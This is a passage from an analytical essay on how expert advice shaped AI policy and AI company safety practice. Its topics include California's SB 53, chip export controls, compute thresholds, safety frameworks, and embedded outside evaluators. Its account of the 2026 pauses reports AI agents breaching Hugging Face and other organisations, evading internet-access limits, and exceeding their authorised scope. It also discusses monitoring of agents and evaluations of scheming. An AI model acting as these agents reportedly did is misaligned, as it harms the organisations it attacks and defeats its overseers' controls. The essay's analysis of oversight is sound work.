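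The change in what the bill required fits Newsom's behaviour better. SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a model, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the earlier bill as the main target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists, and Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* adds that opposition from federal politicians such as Nancy Pelosi hurt that bill's chances. Anthropic supported SB 53. Campaigners offer another explanation, with Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calling the signing the end of a multi-year campaign.

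The report could have mattered even if these explanations are right. It gave Newsom a respectable way to accept a bill from the same senator on the same subject, which lighter duties alone might not have done. The evidence is strong that the report shaped the law's wording and a few of its mechanisms, moderate that it made Newsom more likely to sign, and weak that it was the source of the main duties.

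### The 2022 controls on chip exports to China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make such chips. Earlier controls had mostly applied to named companies, such as Huawei, but the new ones covered the whole country.

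Several groups had already argued for something similar. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn argued that China could build advanced chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the equipment. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, also recommended tighter controls on this equipment.

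The part of the rule on equipment closely resembles this advice, but the part on chips doesn't. Khan and Flynn wanted China to keep depending on imported chips, which would give democracies some say over how China used them, and a country that can't buy the best chips has more reason to make its own. The commission also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip technology, but the administration went further. In a speech three weeks before the rule came out, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, rejected the policy of staying only "a couple of generations" ahead and called for as large a lead as possible.

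The technical thresholds probably came from somewhere else. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works with. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is

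312 × 16 = 4,992

An official with the A100's data sheet could have chosen both numbers without reading any think tank's work. Nvidia soon made the A800, a version for China with a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the Commerce Department dropped the data rate as a condition.

#### Advisers who joined the government

CSET may have had more influence through its staff than its papers. Jason Matheny, its founding director, took a senior White House post on technology and national security in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, ran the National Security Council's technology directorate, and Khan also joined the council's staff. Dafoe emphasises this kind of influence in his field-building model.

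The experts' influence on the chip restrictions is hard to assess because most records of the discussions are not public. The experts may have persuaded the administration to restrict chips, or the administration may have already wanted restrictions and hired experts who agreed. Matheny left the administration to run RAND in July 2022, three months before the rule appeared, but work on it could easily have begun while he was there.

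Earlier policy supports the second explanation. In 2018, before CSET existed, American officials started pressing the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. In 2020 the Trump administration cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, then restricted sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. By the time Matheny and Chhabra arrived, both parties wanted to slow China down.

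The 2022 rule singled out chips for training AI and also covered equipment and expertise. A general wish to be tough on China doesn't explain those choices. Someone in government had to understand that all three mattered, and several of the people in the relevant jobs had spent years studying this. There is moderate evidence that they shaped the rule's design, but only weak evidence that advice caused the United States to restrict chip technology in the first place.

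The design has since changed. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, in return for a share of the revenue. The H200 is far more powerful than the chips the 2022 rule was written to block.

### The computing-power threshold

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

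The idea of monitoring computing power came from researchers. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Other researchers then argued that governments could govern AI through computing power, since it is easier to count than data or ideas and depends on chips from a few suppliers. In July 2023, less than four months before the order, Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold in *Frontier AI Regulation*, giving 10²⁶ operations as an example.

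The order used the same unit and number as the paper, but that doesn't quite prove the paper influenced it. GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to outside estimates. Officials who wanted a threshold just above every existing model, and who counted in powers of ten, would have chosen 10²⁶ with or without the paper. Because several people could have reached the same round number separately, the match is much weaker evidence of influence than a copied sentence would be.

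Companies could also have supplied the number. The White House negotiated voluntary commitments with them over the summer of 2023, and some of Anderljung's co-authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Because the same people were giving both independent advice and industry's advice, the two are hard to separate. The biological threshold doesn't appear in *Frontier AI Regulation*, so officials must have had help from someone else or worked it out themselves.

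There is strong evidence that the government got its method from researchers, because they had been writing about regulating AI by computing power for years before anyone in government did it, but only moderate evidence that this paper supplied the number.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so companies had been under the reporting duty for little more than a year. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to make the reports routine but had not finalized it. A new president who disliked the order could end it by signing another, without refuting the research behind it.

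State law still uses the threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which is the order's own phrase. SB 1047 had used the same number. The European Union's AI Act also has a computing threshold, at 10^25 operations. SB 53 improves on the order by also counting the computing power a developer uses to modify a model after the original training run. This partly addresses the worry that new capabilities may come from later stages of training.

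Once lawmakers had a number they could copy, later advisers had trouble persuading them to replace it. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a computing threshold works best as an easy first filter for finding companies that deserve a closer look. They preferred thresholds based on a model's measured risks or its effects on society, but accepted that these weren't ready to use. California took the number from the revoked order and left the alternatives for its Department of Technology to consider.

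### When governments didn't take the advice

Advisers tend to publicise their successes, so a collection of famous cases would make advice look more influential than it is. Advice failed in California, where the governor vetoed SB 1047 despite support from some scientists, and it also failed in a case in Britain.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise that July in the King's Speech, which set out its planned legislation. Researchers had been asking for such rules for years, so their advice may well have influenced the promise, which is too general to trace to any one source. The bill never appeared, and the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week after the update was published, Parliament's Joint Committee on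 Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

The reported reasons for the delay concern politics and trade, and better research on AI risk wouldn't have changed them. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had put the bill off to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. Lack of evidence is a poor explanation, because Britain had its own institute for testing AI models and had commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, so few governments had better access to expert advice.

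The British case is strong evidence that expert capacity isn't enough to produce a law. It is weaker evidence that the advice had no effect, because ministers could still introduce a bill. The testing institute has continued to work with companies without the legal powers a bill might have given it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026) and no court can enforce it.

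Many advisers had asked for binding rules. So had OpenAI, one of the signatories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), published less than three weeks earlier. Since both the company and its critics wanted a law, industry opposition can't be the whole reason the government chose a voluntary agreement. But companies can disagree about which law they want, and OpenAI might have preferred a single national law mainly because it would replace different rules in each state.

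The accord does match one standard recommendation, the use of outside auditors, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a year before. This is weak evidence that the advice had influence, because auditing is an obvious idea that many people had proposed, and Amodei had already offered to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. The signed terms are voluntary, which is strong evidence that the advice to make such measures binding failed. If a company dismisses its auditor, the government will have no more legal power to object than it had before the signing.

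## Has advice changed what AI companies do?

The six companies that signed the accord can test a model, delay it or stop training it without a law requiring them to. They write most of their own rules for these decisions, and an adviser who persuades a few executives can change those rules quickly. Safety frameworks are the easiest of these rules to trace because developers publish them and usually date each version.

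### How safety frameworks spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in September 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) recommends that a developer settle five things in advance:

- Limits: which test results would show that it is unsafe to make models more capable.
- Protections: which safeguards it needs to contain a catastrophe.
- Evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs.
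- Response: whether it is prepared to pause if a danger arrives before the safeguards do.
- Accountability: how outsiders can check that it keeps its word.

METR thought this could appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought it was too early to worry. It didn't expect voluntary promises to be enough and wanted regulation as well.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy is dated 19 September 2023, a week before METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal. But METR had already been consulting several parties in private, and the policy's wording suggests that Anthropic listened. The policy included a threshold for "autonomous replication and adaptation", METR's name for an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. Anthropic is unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently. This is strong evidence that METR helped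 shape the first framework, and that it did so more through conversation than through the published proposal.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging them. That is plausible, but others were also promoting the idea by then, including Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, who had discussed responsible scaling in a speech.

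At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before the Seoul summit. In the March 2025 edition, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. The Paris deadline probably explains most of the increase. METR still counted twelve in December. An undated list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower.

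So a promise made to governments best explains why nine more frameworks appeared, though METR's proposal helps explain their contents. The table compares the proposal with the twelve policies analysed in METR's December 2025 edition. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| METR's 2023 advice | Nearest element in the frameworks | Companies with it | Companies without it |
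|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Protections | Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Protections | Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Evaluation | Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Evaluation | Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
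| Response | Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had every element METR checked for. A third of the companies set no condition for halting development, the part of the advice that could cost them most. The count is also lenient, because METR recorded only whether an element was present, not how strong it was. For example, an intention to explore outside oversight could count as accountability.

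The companies also chose different dangers to watch for. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind also tracked harmful manipulation and misalignment. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a model rated "High". For a model rated "Critical", it also required them during development.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic loosened several of its rules before it gave up the pledge. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company replaced fixed tests with a broader requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, and turned the autonomous replication threshold into a checkpoint for further study. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly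 Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the dropped promise in May, when Anthropic released the first model to need its third level of safeguards. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

That same month, days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the third level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers in question didn't depend on employees stealing a model. That may be right, but Anthropic can't expect outsiders to accept that argument without evidence when it changed the requirement just before having to meet it.

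PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities outran safety procedures. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

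Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

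The thresholds had also turned out to be hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and newer models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but these results persuaded few people. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need later may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cites a RAND report's judgment that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

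Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when all its competitors with a model that capable can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

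This affects what METR's estimate of 1.9 could have led to. Version 3.0 contains an earlier form of the threshold for faster AI research. Crossing it commits Anthropic to security projects, closer monitoring of its own development and externally reviewed risk reports. It commits Anthropic to a pause only if one of those two situations also applies. With OpenAI close behind or ahead, Anthropic could hardly show that it had a clear lead.

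#### Was it a broken promise?

METR's 2023 advice had already allowed a developer to continue if its rivals' progress was too dangerous to ignore, but only after it had exhausted its other options, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for helping to frame the proposal, later led the development of version 3.0. The new risk reports, due every three to six months, could provide some of the candour METR asked for.

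Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old pledge always had exceptions. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to any case where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it is clearly ahead.

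They worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think a company that blames the lack of collective action should push harder for regulation. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much.

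Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive as they studied the policy. A pledge that Anthropic was unlikely to keep gave it a reason to deny that it had reached a threshold, and they prefer an honest admission. That is reasonable, but they thereby concede much of the critics' case, because an if-then commitment is supposed to bind a company when complying becomes hard. Anthropic did meet the easier part of its commitment by building filters against biological and chemical misuse, and says the policy pushed it to do so. It had also pledged to pause, but dropped that pledge before any situation arose that would have tested it.

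### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work. The sequence helps to separate the possible causes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests |
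| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that its unreleased model, Astra, has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it halted some tests and paused some training |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and limits access to its full cyber abilities |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
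| 20–25 September | An OpenAI agent gets around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announces a wider pause |
| 28 September | News organisations report that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, which uses feedback on a model's behaviour to improve it, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It attributed the slowdown to growing capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity, and its newsletter did not mention the breach. It stressed that other research, smaller training runs and its products would continue.

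OpenAI's framework offers some support for that explanation. A Critical rating calls for safeguards during development, and OpenAI had announced eleven days earlier that it couldn't rule out that rating. But it had also learned four weeks earlier that its agents had attacked another company. Axios reported the pause under the headline *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the plan to rewrite the rules suggests that OpenAI didn't think they had worked. The breach probably made OpenAI willing to pause, while the framework helped determine what it did about Astra. The framework's influence is clearest on 1 September, when a rating defined in advance led OpenAI to restrict access.

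Anthropic's pause followed its incidents more closely than its written policy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It halted the evaluations because its models had breached outside systems during them. The February version of its policy had removed all references to cyber operations, according to Williams and Freund, and gave little reason for such a pause.

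OpenAI's wider pause in September is the best evidence that incidents change what AI companies do. It covered other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Both explanations involve agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This resembles an if-then commitment, but OpenAI set the condition after the event and gave no measurable test.

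The shelved model is harder to classify because the warning came from OpenAI's own tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. METR and others had recommended testing before release. But none of the three dangers that OpenAI's framework tracked in December 2025 was an AI system exceeding its instructions. Google DeepMind's category of misalignment would have been a closer match. The advice to test seems to have helped, but OpenAI probably didn't base its decision on a threshold written in advance.

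Outside pressure is a weaker explanation for the August pauses. The Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, for instance, did not open until September. The inquiry and the bad publicity could have influenced OpenAI's later decisions, but there is no good way to separate their effects from those of the incidents that caused them.

The pauses also bear on Anthropic's argument that one company can't reasonably stop alone. Each company announced its own pause without a treaty or a binding promise from its rivals. But the August pauses were short and partial, and the two strongest competitors had similar problems at the same time, so the pauses don't show that either would stop for a year while the other carried on.

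### Letting outside evaluators in

ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay proposed three steps: evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A letter from employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed the same theme. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access".

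Specialists had been building the case for this since at least 2024. Outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites earlier warnings that this was too late, because a model can do harm while a company is still using it internally. The Hugging Face breach happened well before outsiders would have tested the model. The proposal was already available when the incidents gave companies a reason to accept it, which broadly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

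OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot from 21 July to 11 August in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. The pilot began the day after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. Agreements involving confidential code and special computers usually take longer than a day to negotiate, so OpenAI had probably agreed to the pilot before it discovered the link.

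The researchers found several weaknesses, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its live safeguards. This is one of the clearest cases of advice directly changing what a company did, although the researchers hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

A separate investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows why time on site matters. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that three outside researchers initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually got six. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

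#### What the companies had delivered by December

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees got company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

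OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a lot between evaluators. The table draws on NDTV's account of Anthropic's arrangements, thezvi's account of OpenAI's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the evaluators' own announcements.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six people, close to employee level | No approval needed; METR can publicly challenge redactions |
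| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Models and records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers' controls | Six people for four months, with approved staff | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions limit them |
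| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with approved models and researchers | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", without a detailed definition | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes reasonably close to the pledge. However, Anthropic chose its own evaluator and can still remove evidence, as it did from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

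OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said Altman had overpromised and the company wanted to "quietly walk back" his promise.

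OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A short trial is a sensible way to start when outside staff could carry trade secrets to a rival. The trial would be easier to accept as a first step if OpenAI had committed to a date for the access Altman described.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* suggests that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI mentioned its commitments under the White House accord only as something the assessments would "also support". California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, too late to have prompted the agreement, because the terms had been under negotiation since at least October. The accord may have kept the programme going, but Altman had made his promise 17 days before anyone signed the accord.

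Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. By December it was too early to tell whether OpenAI would take the findings into account. Even Transluce's six weeks, counted from its announcement on 13 November, would not end until Christmas, and Apollo's four months would run into March 2027.

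None of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. In its February policy, Anthropic promises an outside review of its own compliance about once a year, but the reviewer will check only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.
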